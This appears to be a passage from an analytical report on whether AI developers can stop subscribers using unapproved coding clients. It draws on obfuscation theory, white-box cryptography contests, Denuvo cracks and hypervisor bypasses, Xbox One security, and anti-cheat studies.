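Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet even this definition for all programs. Their proof constructs programs that reveal a fact to anyone who has the code, in any form, but not to someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A simplified example has two modes. In the first, the program returns zero for every input except a secret password, for which it returns a secret reply. In the second, it takes another program's code as input, runs it on the password, and reports whether the secret reply comes out.

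Someone who holds the code can give the first mode's code to the second mode as input and get a yes, which shows that the program contains a working password. Someone who can only send inputs has no code to submit and would have to guess the password, so they cannot distinguish this program from one that always returns zero in its first mode. No amount of obfuscation prevents this, because the test works on any code that behaves the same way.

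The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time and the obfuscated program only approximately preserves the original's behaviour. Barak and colleagues also built digital signature schemes that are secure by the usual definition, but whose secret key anyone can compute from any program that produces the signatures. This second result is the closest to attestation, because an attesting client in effect signs its requests.

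The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program. It does not show that secrets can be extracted from every program. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and add that other ways of making programs unintelligible could still be useful for software protection. Some simple programs can be hidden well. In 2005, Goldwasser and Kalai noted in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that Canetti and Wee had shown how to obfuscate point functions, which respond to a single input, as a password check does.

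Goldwasser and Kalai doubted that this success would extend to most programs of interest. They found that obfuscation is impossible for a much wider range of programs when the attacker has relevant information besides the obfuscated code. A subscriber studying a harness is in roughly that position, since they have the rest of the program and a record of past requests.

A particular attestation routine may be very hard to analyse, but its maker cannot cite a theorem to prove it. In an essay about the 2001 result, Barak calls this "fuzzy security". Nobody has stated exactly what the method protects, so nobody can test the claim. Ordinary testing is weak evidence of security, because an attacker will deliberately try unusual cases that the testers never thought of. Barak describes the usual history as a cycle in which someone builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, somebody breaks it, and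 the industry builds another or lobbies for laws against breaking it.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Later research replaced the impossible ideal with a weaker one, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires only that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator that meets this requirement is as good as any efficient obfuscator can be.

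*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts that Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate obfuscation scheme for general programs in 2013, and that Jain, Lin and Sahai later built one from well-founded assumptions, meaning mathematical problems that cryptographers already had good reason to believe were hard to solve. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) note in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that a quantum computer could break such constructions.

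The more immediate obstacle is the computing time and storage that iO requires. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, revised June 2026) states that iO "remains far from practical". It estimates that its design makes one step at least 2^118 times faster (a number with 36 digits), which indicates how unusable the earlier version of that step was, but another step still dominates the running time. Suegami belongs to Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team that is trying to build working tools. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, an article from the cryptography podcast Zero Knowledge, which interviewed the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce 50 gigabytes.

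A program with four input bits has only sixteen possible inputs, so anyone could list all its answers in a table. PSE's *Machina iO* (2026), the team's plan for the year, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter and described reaching it as the first practical obfuscation beyond the scale of a lookup table. An attestation routine has to process a whole coding request, which may be hundreds of thousands of characters long, although it could first reduce the request to a short fingerprint.

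If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) became efficient enough to use, it could hide a key inside such a routine as well as any method could. But an obfuscated program must, by definition, give the same output as the original for every input. If the original routine returns a valid value for any request, so does the obfuscated one, for anybody who has a copy. Even perfect obfuscation would therefore leave code lifting possible unless the routine also checked its surroundings, which users can falsify on machines they control.

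### How hidden keys fared in public contests

White-box cryptography, the practical counterpart of this theory, is meant to hide a key inside a program that uses the key, even from someone with complete control of the machine. Chow and colleagues introduced the idea in 2002, and companies use it for DRM and mobile payments.

WhibOx (2019), which runs a public contest in white-box cryptography, explains that industry wanted this way of hiding keys inside software, but secure designs were very hard to produce, so some companies built their own and relied on keeping the technique secret. Researchers broke the first published designs in 2004 and most later ones soon after they appeared. In 2016 a team published a largely automatic attack that worked on most existing designs. By January 2023, every publicly known design for a standard symmetric cipher had been broken.

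The contests are a fairer test because they let designers keep their methods secret. Each entrant submits a program that encrypts or signs with a hidden key, the organisers publish the program, and anyone may try to recover the key. An entry's score grows with the square of the time its key stays hidden.

| Contest | Algorithm | Entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES (encryption) | 94 | All broken, the strongest after 28 days |
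| 2019 | AES (encryption) | 27 | Three outlasted the contest, then fell 51 days after publication |
| 2021 | ECDSA (signatures) | 97 | All broken within two days |
| 2024 | ECDSA (signatures) | 47 | All broken, the strongest after almost five days |

Attackers eventually broke all 265 entries, and only three lasted until their contest closed. Most were broken quickly. In 2017, 86% of the entries lasted less than a day, and attackers recorded 877 breaks, about nine per entry.

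The signature contests are the most relevant to attestation, because a client would often prove its identity by signing something. The scoreboard from WhibOx (2024) suggests that even the best teams could not protect a signing key for a week. The two highest-scoring designs came from IDEMIA, a payment and identity technology company, and a group mostly at Germany's federal office for information security. Each team's attacking score equals the other's design score, which under the contest's rules means that each broke the other's best entry.

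These results probably understate how long a protected routine would last in a real product. Contestants had the source code of a small, isolated program and knew that it contained a key. In a harness, they would first have to find the routine in a large body of compiled code. However, the winners in 2024 received $600 each, less than a heavy Claude user could save in a month by staying on a flat rate. People have a stronger motive to break a commercial check, and once one person succeeds, everyone who wants the same saving can benefit.

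### What software checks can still do

A computed value is harder to imitate than a declared name, which takes no skill to copy, or a traffic pattern, which takes patience to match. Recovering or reusing the protected routine that produces the value takes reverse-engineering expertise that few subscribers have. Most people who would switch clients to save money will not do this themselves, so the check works against them until someone else publishes a solution. It therefore helps the developer much more when each user has to break it privately than when an open-source project can distribute a solution.

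Checks also catch careless imitation. With little effort, a developer can detect an outside harness that sends outdated headers or omits a value the approved client now sends. OpenCode's interruption in January happened this way. Such a check may be worth having even if experts can easily defeat it.

The main advantage of software checks is that the developer can change them. A new routine makes an imitator repeat some of the work, and the developer can ship different versions to different customers so that one solution does not work on all of them. Contest results suggest that a new design might delay an imitator by days or weeks.

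How much protection an update adds depends on how different the new version is. If only the secret changes, attackers can reuse most of their analysis of the old version. General-purpose attacks, including AI systems that reverse engineer programs, also reduce the work of analyzing a new version from scratch. Frequent updates burden honest customers too. The server has to accept the previous version until they have had time to update, and attackers can keep using a break of that version in the meantime. A company that tests each release before its staff may install it will want weeks, which may be longer than the protection lasts.

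Game publishers pay for this kind of delay when they buy copy protection such as Denuvo, because a new game earns much of its money soon after release. A subscription earns money continuously, so a developer that relies on a software check has to keep renewing that check for as long as it sells the plan.

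## Copy protection on games, video and consoles

Game publishers have paid for this kind of delay since 2014, and film companies and console makers have faced the same problem for longer. All of them sell something that must work on a machine the customer controls. Their experience is the best available evidence of how long a protection lasts on such machines and how much money the delay is worth.

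### Encrypted content, a licence and a key

In DRM for video, the publisher encrypts the film once under a content key and can then let anyone download the encrypted file, which is useless without the key. When a customer presses play, the player requests a licence from a licence server. The server checks the account and returns a licence encrypted so that only that player can open it. The licence contains the content key and conditions such as an expiry date or a maximum picture quality. The player then decrypts the film a little at a time and sends it to the screen.

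This works well against someone who intercepts the file or the licence on the way. It works much less well against the customer, because the customer's own device has to use the key and display the decrypted picture. Designers try to make both steps hard for the customer to inspect, using either obfuscated software, which has the limits already described, or a shielded part of the chip.

Games are harder to protect than films in one respect, because the licence check is code inside the program, and a skilled person can remove it and leave a working game. Publishers therefore buy anti-tamper software, which detects changes to the program and stops it running. The best-known product is Denuvo Anti-Tamper, from Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, it ties each copy to a fingerprint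 of the buyer's hardware and contacts Denuvo's servers periodically. It also runs parts of the game inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that an analyst must understand to make sense of the code.

Copy protection causes problems for some paying customers. Many players blame Denuvo for stuttering and low frame rates, which the company denies. *Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2023) recounts an incident in which people who had bought Batman Arkham Knight could not play it because their computers could not reach Denuvo's servers.

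### Denuvo's times to first crack

The usual measure of a game's copy protection is the time from release to the first working pirated copy. Tom's Hardware gives enough dates to track this interval for Denuvo from the beginning.

| Period | How long the protection held |
|---|---|
| 2014, first version | About a month |
| 2016 version | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Often less than a day after a game's release |
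| 2018 to 2019 | Weeks or months per game, until a full crack in 2019 |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked, and the rest fell well after release |
| Early 2026 | Hours, through a new kind of bypass |

Denuvo's protection became much stronger when the company changed the design, then weakened once crackers had learned the new one. In 2018, for instance, an additional layer of obfuscation strengthened the protection for about a year.

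The long period after 2020 with few Denuvo cracks is weaker evidence of strong protection than it looks. Tom's Hardware reports that apparently only two people were working on Denuvo in those years, first Empress and then voices38, and that each game took them weeks or months. A game could therefore stay uncracked because nobody had got round to cracking it. DSOGaming reports that voices38 cracked Hogwarts Legacy more than three years after its release in February 2023. The same person cracked Resident Evil Requiem, a newer game with newer protection, about a month and a half after its release in February 2026.

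The same scarcity would protect an AI developer less, because everyone who wants to imitate a particular harness is working on the same program. Game crackers had to repeat much of their work for every title.

### Bypasses on release day

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a different method, which leaves the game and its protection almost untouched. It relies on a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system and normally hosts virtual machines. When Denuvo's code checks details of the computer, the hypervisor returns the values needed to pass. Tom's Hardware calls this a bypass and uses "crack" only for changes to the game's own program that remove or disable the protection.

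Once other groups adopted the method, pirates had Resident Evil Requiem running about an hour after its release and Crimson Desert running on its launch day. In April 2026, PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games* reported that the main forum tracking cracks listed every non-VR Denuvo game as cracked or bypassed. Pirates had defeated the protection on Capcom's Pragmata two days before its official release.

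Denuvo runs as an ordinary application, so anything that controls the layers below it can deceive it. KiriGiri, one of the bypass's developers, argued that Denuvo would therefore never be able to detect the method properly. The game was genuine, which matters for client-side attestation. If Denuvo had reported to a server, the server would have received a correct report that the program was unmodified, even though the program was wrong about the system it was running on.

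The bypass made users' computers less secure, because they had to switch off several Windows protections, including the check that stops unidentified companies' drivers from loading, and install a stranger's software at a level where it could control the whole machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses*, the distributors supplied a tool for turning the protections back on afterwards, but the outlet doubted that the average user would bother.

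Some pirates took the danger seriously. FitGirl, who compresses and redistributes pirated games, at first refused to carry the bypasses but changed her position when a later version required fewer concessions. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) found no major security incident linked to the bypasses by the end of March, though they were only weeks old. There was still demand for ordinary cracks, because they don't need the changes to Windows that the bypasses require. An AI subscriber who keeps an employer's source code on the same computer would have more to lose than someone with a machine for games, and might reasonably decide that a cheaper plan was not worth the risk.

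Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, told TorrentFreak that the company was preparing updated versions for the affected games. He said the updates would not reduce performance and Denuvo would not move below Windows to fight the bypasses there. Soon afterward, TechSpot reported a first sign of stronger protection: the bypass group DenuvOwO needed a few days instead of hours to bypass the Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection.

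Other possible responses would have burdened customers. HotHardware reported a claim that the publisher 2K might require some games to check in online every 14 days. FitGirl thought Irdeto could require a new licence every day, which would annoy paying players and might not stop the bypass.

By the autumn Irdeto had added protection aimed at hypervisors, but on 29 October a group called ARTIFACT released a bypass for Phantom Blade Zero. PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом защиты Denuvo для Phantom Blade Zero* reported that release-day breaks had returned. In November, according to PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили крякфиксы для гипервизор-взломов с последней Denuvo*, the group fixed crashes in its bypasses for the newest Denuvo version. The word "returned" suggests that release-day breaks had stopped for a time. Irdeto's update may have caused this, but DenuvOwO had also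 stopped work a month earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the update caused.

### The lawsuit against voices38

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over cracks for 26 games. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of them. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the company relied on the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks, which lets anyone harmed by a bypass sue. He knew of no earlier case of Denuvo suing a cracker in a US court.

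The cracker, voices38, had released five Denuvo games on one day earlier that month, and the list of 26 was out of date when Denuvo filed it. Denuvo asked for damages and an order covering every past, present and future game. voices38 replied on Reddit, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal."

DenuvOwO, which the suit did not name, reacted more strongly and had disbanded by 27 September, after bypassing the protection on more than 60 well-known games. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, also quotes a forum user who suspected that every release contained the source code, so that somebody else could easily take over. ARTIFACT's release a month later fits that prediction, although there is no evidence that ARTIFACT used DenuvOwO's code.

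Denuvo still did not know whom it was suing. It had asked Discord, Reddit and Valve (which runs the Steam game store) for the cracker's details, and Valve and Reddit had answered that they needed a legal order. The court authorised subpoenas on 16 October. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, describes what came back:

- Discord sent one page for a deleted account, with no email address, phone number or IP address.
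- Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing.
- Valve produced records for seven Steam accounts with seven different email addresses, and billing and login data pointing to several countries, among them Germany, Brazil and India.

Someone changed one of the Steam accounts to "[deleted]" on the day the court approved the subpoenas. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that in late November Denuvo asked for 90 more days, until 15 March 2027. The company wants to pursue email providers, internet providers, a private file-sharing site and the cracker's cryptocurrency addresses, and would need further court permission for most of these. voices38 released cracks of Atomfall in October and Phantom Blade Zero in November.

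Legal action can work much better against someone with a known address. In 2018 Denuvo complained to the Bulgarian authorities about a cracker called Voksi. PCGamesN's *Denuvo takes legal action against cracker Voksi* reports that police seized his computers and that his group's website went down. He said he could not continue. OpenCode is in a similar position, with a public project and a named creator, and Anthropic's legal request worked at once. The same request to an anonymous developer might have achieved nothing, as Denuvo's suit has so far. Van der Sar points out that the suit could still be useful without a name, because a default judgment would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed.

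### What a delay is worth

Irdeto claims only to hold off piracy during a game's first weeks on sale. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how much those weeks are worth, using 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated them. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that he combined the number of new user reviews with, for single-player games, the average number of active players. He then compared games before and after a crack appeared. The comparison depends on cracks arriving more or less at random, and he found some support for that. TechSpot reports that price, genre and popularity did not predict which games would be cracked quickly.

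WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports an estimate that a game whose protection fails in the first week earns about 20% less in total than it would have with the protection intact. The loss is about 5% if the crack comes six weeks after release, and close to zero at twelve weeks. KitGuru reports that a crack reduced revenue by about 19% in each week it was available.

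These numbers fit a simple rule. A crack costs the publisher about a fifth of whatever revenue is still to come:

loss ≈ 0.2 × (share of total revenue not yet earned when the crack appears)

A 5% loss at week six then means about a quarter of the revenue arrives after that point. Protection that lasts six weeks therefore saves roughly three quarters of the revenue at risk from piracy. Volckmann concluded there was little reason to keep Denuvo on a game for more than three months, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. Publishers often remove it, though most probably wait about a year, according to KitGuru.

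The estimates are indirect, and press accounts differ on what the 15% average means. TechSpot describes it as the share of revenue that Denuvo protected, while heise online describes it as the shortfall of cracked games over the first twelve weeks. The overall pattern of the estimates is believable because it depends mostly on how fast game sales decline, which is not in dispute.

Subscription revenue arrives more evenly than game sales. Suppose a developer's plan earns the same amount every week, and an imitation of its client appears after six weeks. The developer has protected six of 52 weeks, or about 12% of the year's revenue, where the game publisher would have protected three quarters. A client check that lasted as long as a good Denuvo version would therefore be worth much less to the developer than Denuvo is to the publisher.

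The 20% figure does not apply to AI plans either. A pirate who would never have bought the game costs the publisher nothing, but an AI developer has to run the model for every request from an unapproved client. A heavy user therefore costs the developer money even if that user would never have paid API prices.

### The Xbox One

The Xbox One console's protection has the strongest record of any discussed here. Microsoft launched the console in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its security at the hardware level until March 2026.

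Microsoft planned for an attacker who owned the console. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk by a Microsoft engineer who worked on the console, began by observing that pirates had modified every earlier console. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares the task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory while still letting anyone with the right key enter easily.

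Microsoft and the chip maker AMD designed a custom processor for the purpose. Its designers assumed an attacker could read or alter anything outside the chip, including the hard drive, flash storage and main memory. Data from those places had to be checked before it could be trusted, so they had to change the software as well as the hardware. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), Microsoft's slides on using the same ideas more widely, cites an old rule of computer security that a machine is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, and adds, "We aspire to do more".

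Microsoft also limited what a successful attacker would gain. In his abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), security researcher Markus Gaasedelen describes separate protection for applications, the core of the operating system, the hypervisor and the system firmware. Microsoft signs each layer and ties it to keys that change between versions, so someone who broke one version could not use the result to decrypt or run later updates and games.

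The boot ROM, a small program that runs first when the console starts, had to sit outside this arrangement. Microsoft had it built permanently into the chip. Gaasedelen presented an attack on it at the RE//verse conference in 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* identifies the method as fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip so that it makes an error, and calls it the first successful compromise at that level after roughly 12 years. Microsoft cannot repair the boot ROM in consoles it has already sold.

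The result covers only the original Xbox One. Weston's slides had already listed protection against this kind of physical attack as a feature of a later model, the Xbox One X. The attack also requires physical access to the console, whereas a software bypass can spread to thousands of computers in an afternoon.

People may have had little reason to attack this console. Commenters on Hacker News argued that its games were also available on PC, where piracy and cheating were easier. Microsoft also offered an official developer mode that let owners install their own software, including emulators of old consoles. This removed a motive for skilled hobbyists, who often do the early work of breaking a console even if they have no interest in piracy.

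One console is not enough to separate the effect of motive from the effect of design. Semiconductor Engineering notes that other consoles of the same generation were eventually hacked, but they differed from the Xbox One in both respects. The design must have mattered a good deal, since 12 years is a long time for nobody to succeed, even out of curiosity or for the reputation. Still, developer mode cost little compared with a custom chip. OpenAI has done something similar by letting subscribers use outside harnesses, and Google by letting them launch its official harness from other programs. All three give skilled people a permitted way to do things that would otherwise require breaking something.

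Microsoft sold the whole console, chose its processor, wrote its operating system and could decide which programs ran. The harder problem for an AI developer that sells access to a model through a customer's laptop is that it can do none of this and must depend on whatever security the laptop's maker has provided.

### Withdrawing a leaked key

A leaked key does less damage if its issuer can revoke it. To allow this, video systems give different keys to different devices, or at least to different models. If someone extracts the key from one model of television and publishes it, a streaming service can stop issuing licences to that key. Discs play without contacting a server, so a company that sells films on disc can only make future discs that the leaked key does not open. The key will still open the discs already sold.

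Revoking a television model's key also harms honest owners, because their televisions stop working with the service until the manufacturer supplies a new key. A company will hesitate to do that to a popular product. Giving every device its own key avoids most of the harm, but the company then needs a secure way to install the keys. The Xbox One's changing keys also limit the damage from a leaked key, since they protect later content even if Microsoft never learns of the leak.

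Revocation never recovers a film that someone has already decrypted, because the copy no longer needs a key. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026) found 19,033 different titles on the Telegram channels it observed. It put the loss to rights holders at $17.49 billion, assuming that one view in a hundred meant somebody watched the title and represented lost revenue. The dollar figure depends on that assumption, but the count of titles shows how little a licence server can do once a decrypted copy is circulating.

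### Copied content and a hosted model

A pirated game contains everything needed to play it, so the publisher cannot switch it off, change its protection or even tell that anyone is using it. Once one person has cracked a game, everyone else can play copies of the cracked version. Irdeto can strengthen the protection on the next game, but the cracked copy of the last one will still run in ten years.

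Someone who breaks an AI company's client check can send requests that the server accepts, but they do not get the model itself, so they still need the server to accept each new request. The developer can change the check overnight, and everyone using the workaround then loses access at once, as OpenCode's users did in January.

A hosted service can therefore make up for a weak check by replacing it regularly. A check can nearly always be broken, so how long each break takes matters more than whether one is possible. Suppose a developer changes its check every eight weeks and imitators need six weeks to break each new one. The check then works three quarters of the time, for as long as the developer keeps replacing it. If imitators need only two days, it works less than 4% of the time, and the developer would have to release new versions almost daily to do much better.

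Denuvo's experience in 2026 suggests a limit to this strategy. Each earlier version had forced crackers to redo much of their work, but the hypervisor method exploited all the versions' dependence on an operating system that the user could feed false information. Irdeto changed the protection, and release-day bypasses returned within months. A developer gains little by changing a secret every week if imitators can run the genuine program and use its output.

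A developer that hosts its model has another advantage over game publishers, because the harness already contacts the developer's server at every step. An extra check therefore need not lock out any more users when the network fails. Players resent a single-player game that has to contact a server, because nothing else about the game requires a connection.

Workarounds also inconvenience their users. Once a pirate has downloaded a game, the dispute between crackers and publishers no longer affects them. But someone who relies on an unapproved client for daily work depends on its maintainers to repair it after every change, and may lose a day's work when they are slow. Short interruptions could be enough to persuade many such users to pay for an approved route, even if experts could still break every check the developer built.

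Some parts of an AI service, however, are like films in that the company cannot take them back once they have been copied. The harness is a file on the customer's computer, and Anthropic could not recall the Claude Code source after thousands of people had copied it. Users also have copies of the model's answers. If a rival uses a disguised client to collect millions of answers to train its own model, closing the account the next day only stops it from collecting more.

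## Anti-cheat software in online games

An online multiplayer game is more like a hosted AI model than a film or a single-player game is. The publisher runs each match on its own servers, so, like an AI developer, it can change its checks or block a player at any time. Players can inspect and modify the client on their own computers, and some badly want to, because a cheat can show them opponents through walls or aim for them.

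Researchers call an attacker who controls the device at the end of the connection a "man at the end". *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*, from the University of Birmingham, contrasts cheats with viruses. The owner of an infected computer wants the virus gone, but a cheater installs the cheat on purpose and helps it work. An AI subscriber who installs an unapproved client is in the same position as the cheater.

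### What anti-cheat software checks

The simplest checks examine the game itself. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos et al., 2024) describes the usual methods, pieced together from forums where cheat developers discuss them. The anti-cheat software hashes each game file and compares the result with a list of valid hashes. It repeats the comparison on the copy in memory while the game runs, because a cheat may alter the running program without changing the files. It also looks for foreign code inside the game and tries to block debuggers, which programmers use to watch a program run step by step.

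Anti-cheat software that runs as an ordinary application has the same weakness as Denuvo, because a cheat in a lower layer can deceive it. Most large publishers have therefore moved the monitor into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect every other program. Windows normally loads a kernel component, or driver, only if it carries an approved signature, which cheat sellers usually cannot obtain. Some cheats still get in through faults in other companies' signed drivers. In 2020 Riot Games, which makes Valorant and League of Legends, introduced a monitor called Vanguard that started with the computer and stayed running, because a cheat that reached the kernel first could hide from anything that loaded later.

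Even a monitor that starts early depends on whatever ran before it, so publishers began to set requirements for players' computers. Secure Boot stops a computer from starting an operating system loader that lacks a trusted signature. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 would require PCs to have Secure Boot and a TPM, the security chip described earlier, and that remote attestation would follow at launch in November.

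Activision explained in its June 2026 update that cheaters can sometimes manipulate a check that runs on their own PC into reporting that nothing is wrong, so Microsoft's servers appraise the evidence instead. Microsoft is the verifier and Activision the relying party, which makes this a working example of remote attestation on consumer PCs. The attestation covers only the state of the machine, so RICOCHET, Activision's anti-cheat system, still has to detect cheats.

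Publishers also run checks that need nothing from the player's machine. Koskinas, who runs anti-cheat at Riot, explains in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that modern game servers simulate the match themselves and reject impossible requests, such as one for infinite ammunition. A server cannot reject a shot that a very good player might have made, so Riot also compares players' performance statistics, which mostly catches the most blatant cheaters.

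According to *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating in Online Multiplayer* (2025), validating every action on the server adds load and delay, so many commercial games partly trust the client. Statistical detection also needs large sets of labelled matches, which smaller studios often lack. A less demanding measure is to limit the data sent to the client. Silva reports in *Call of Duty* that Activision is adding "server culling" to Modern Warfare 4 to counter cheats that let players see through walls. The server withholds the positions of opponents the player could not see, so cheats cannot display them.

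A publisher that catches a cheater bans the account, but the cheater can often open or buy another. Many publishers therefore record serial numbers from the computer's parts and ban the machine as well. The key inside a TPM is useful for this because the computer's owner cannot easily change it. Koskinas writes that Riot requires accounts it has restricted to use a TPM built into the processor, since a separate chip can be replaced for about $5. Hardware bans also make cheats more expensive to develop, because a failed experiment can get the developer's computer banned.

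### Defence strength and the price of cheats

Collins and colleagues at Birmingham tried to measure whether these defenses make cheating harder. They first identified 80 websites that sold cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America, each with more than 5,000 visits a month. The sites were professional shops with customer reviews, card payments and subscriptions of roughly $10 to $240 a month. Assuming that 0.7% to 4% of visitors bought something, as is usual in online retail, they estimated that the sites had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and earned $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. Payment records from one lawsuit suggest that these estimates are low. The seller had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game over a period for which the method estimated at most 3,699 sales.

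The researchers then tested the defences of 11 popular shooting games between September and December 2023. They wrote 14 experiments, most of which attempted one thing a cheat would need to do, and ran each in the game's menu and during a match. They recorded whether the anti-cheat software blocked the attempt, crashed the game, banned the player at once, banned the player later or did nothing. They ranked the games from these results, giving credit for severe punishments, and converted each game's rank to a number between 0.1 and 0.9.

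The study measured the price of cheating as the average price of each game's cheats across 21 sites. It measured reliability by tracking nine sites for 37 days, using the status pages where many sellers tell customers which cheats are working. The table lists the games from the strongest defence to the weakest.

| Game | Where the monitor runs | Cheats tracked | Average time working |
|---|---|---|---|
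| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 17 | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 29 | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 9 | 87.7% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 16 | 83.3% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 17 | 83.4% |
| Overwatch 2 | Ordinary application | 10 | 73.8% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 25 | 77.2% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 15 | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Ordinary application | 11 | 86.2% |
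| Team Fortress 2 | Ordinary application | 1 | 100% |
| Battlefield 1 | No separate monitor | 3 | 98% |

Cheats were more expensive for games with stronger defences (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). They were also out of order more often, with a correlation of −0.765 between the strength of a game's defences and the time its cheats were working. The number of players was almost uncorrelated with price (−0.101), which counts against the alternative explanation that sellers charge more where there are more customers.

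With only eleven games in the sample, the true correlation between strength and price could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99 by the usual approximation, and the one between strength and working time anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9. The price result is therefore much firmer than the working-time result, which also relies on pages written by sellers with a motive to exaggerate. The scores leave out server-side detection, and they give no credit for recognising known cheats because the researchers did not want to use real cheats in live matches.

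Running anti-cheat software in the kernel did not guarantee a strong defence. Warzone's monitor was a kernel driver but detected none of the experiments aimed at the kernel. Overwatch 2, which had no kernel driver, scored better than Warzone, partly because its publisher, Blizzard, bans players for lighter offences and asks for a new phone number with each account.

Strong defences also did not drive cheats off the market. Cheats were on sale for every game, and Fortnite, with the second-strongest defence, had the most. In every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked for the whole 37 days. Even in Valorant, where half the cheats might be down on a typical day, a customer who chose the right one would have had no interruption.

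Updates had a similar effect. After one patch to The Finals, half of the cheats that the researchers were tracking went offline within a day. A few days later, another patch that mentioned changes to the anti-cheat policy took five cheats offline for two to seven days. The sellers had paying customers waiting, so they repaired their products quickly. Makers of unapproved clients who worked at that speed would defeat each new client check within days.

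The study assumes that the attacker has less control over the computer than its owner could have. The cheater runs an unaltered copy of Windows without kernel privileges, because a seller needs a product that ordinary customers can install. This gives the publisher's monitor an advantage over the cheat that an AI developer would not have if its check ran as an ordinary application, as Claude Code does.

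### Publishers' figures from 2025 and 2026

Publishers have tightened their requirements since the study, and several now release their own figures on the results. Outsiders cannot check most of these figures.

Players have mostly complied with the machine requirements. *Raising the Bar* (2026) reports that more than 4.8 million players turned on Secure Boot after EA, which publishes the Battlefield series, introduced the requirement. The post *Battlefield 6*, which community manager EA_Leeuw wrote about a month after the game's launch, reports that the share of players with Secure Boot rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during the open beta, and that 1.5% of PC players still could not turn it on at the time of the post. *New Fortnite Anti-Cheat PC Requirements and Latest Legal Action* reports that Epic Games extended Fortnite's PC requirements on 19 February 2026.

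The number of blocked cheating attempts is a poor measure of success, because one cheater can make many attempts and a defence that nobody attacks would block none. EA counted 26.7 million prevented attempts across 20 games in the year to September 2026. EA_Leeuw prefers the share of matches that a cheater affects, which was about 2% in the week after Battlefield 6 launched in October 2025. Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*, reports a share of 3.41% at the end of September 2026. EA may have calculated the two figures slightly differently, since the later one includes suspects whom players reported but EA could not prove to be cheating. Still, the share does not seem to have fallen in the game's first year, despite Secure Boot, a TPM requirement and a kernel monitor.

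Activision's best anti-cheat figures come from the Black Ops 7 beta, before cheat sellers had had months to adapt. In *Ready for Launch* (2025), Activision said that nearly 99% of matches in the beta were free of cheaters. MP1st's *Black Ops 7 Anti-Cheat Seems to Be Working* quotes the company's claim that it stopped 97% of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first sign-in.

The most useful comparison comes from Riot Games, which measured cheating in League of Legends before and after adding Vanguard in 2024. The share of ranked matches with a cheater fell below 1% for the first time in nearly four years, and Riot had banned more than 175,000 accounts by then. By June 2026, Koskinas put the share at about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across League of Legends and Valorant. Riot appears to count only cheaters it eventually caught, so the true share is probably higher, but the drop is hard to explain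 without Vanguard.

Some cheaters have switched to separate devices, attached to the computer or the controller, that read the game's memory or send false input. Integrity checks on the game do not detect these devices. Koskinas still ranks kernel cheats as the most popular kind, because the devices cost more, up to $6,000 each. Riot responded to the devices by requiring an extra memory protection on accounts that had used them. Esports News UK's *Riot's Vanguard update has BSOD cheater hardware after nuking DMA cheat systems* (2026) quotes a post in which Koskinas denied some reports that an update in May 2026 had destroyed the hardware.

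AI developers can expect a similar move if they make their clients hard to imitate. The nearest equivalent is an outside program that operates a genuine, unmodified harness, which would still pass a check. Anthropic and Google already allow some forms of this.

Koskinas also reports that AI coding agents have increased the number of cheats, many of them unique to one user. Software that recognises known cheats is of little use against single-user cheats. Riot concentrates on detecting the ways into the kernel, which are far fewer than the cheats.

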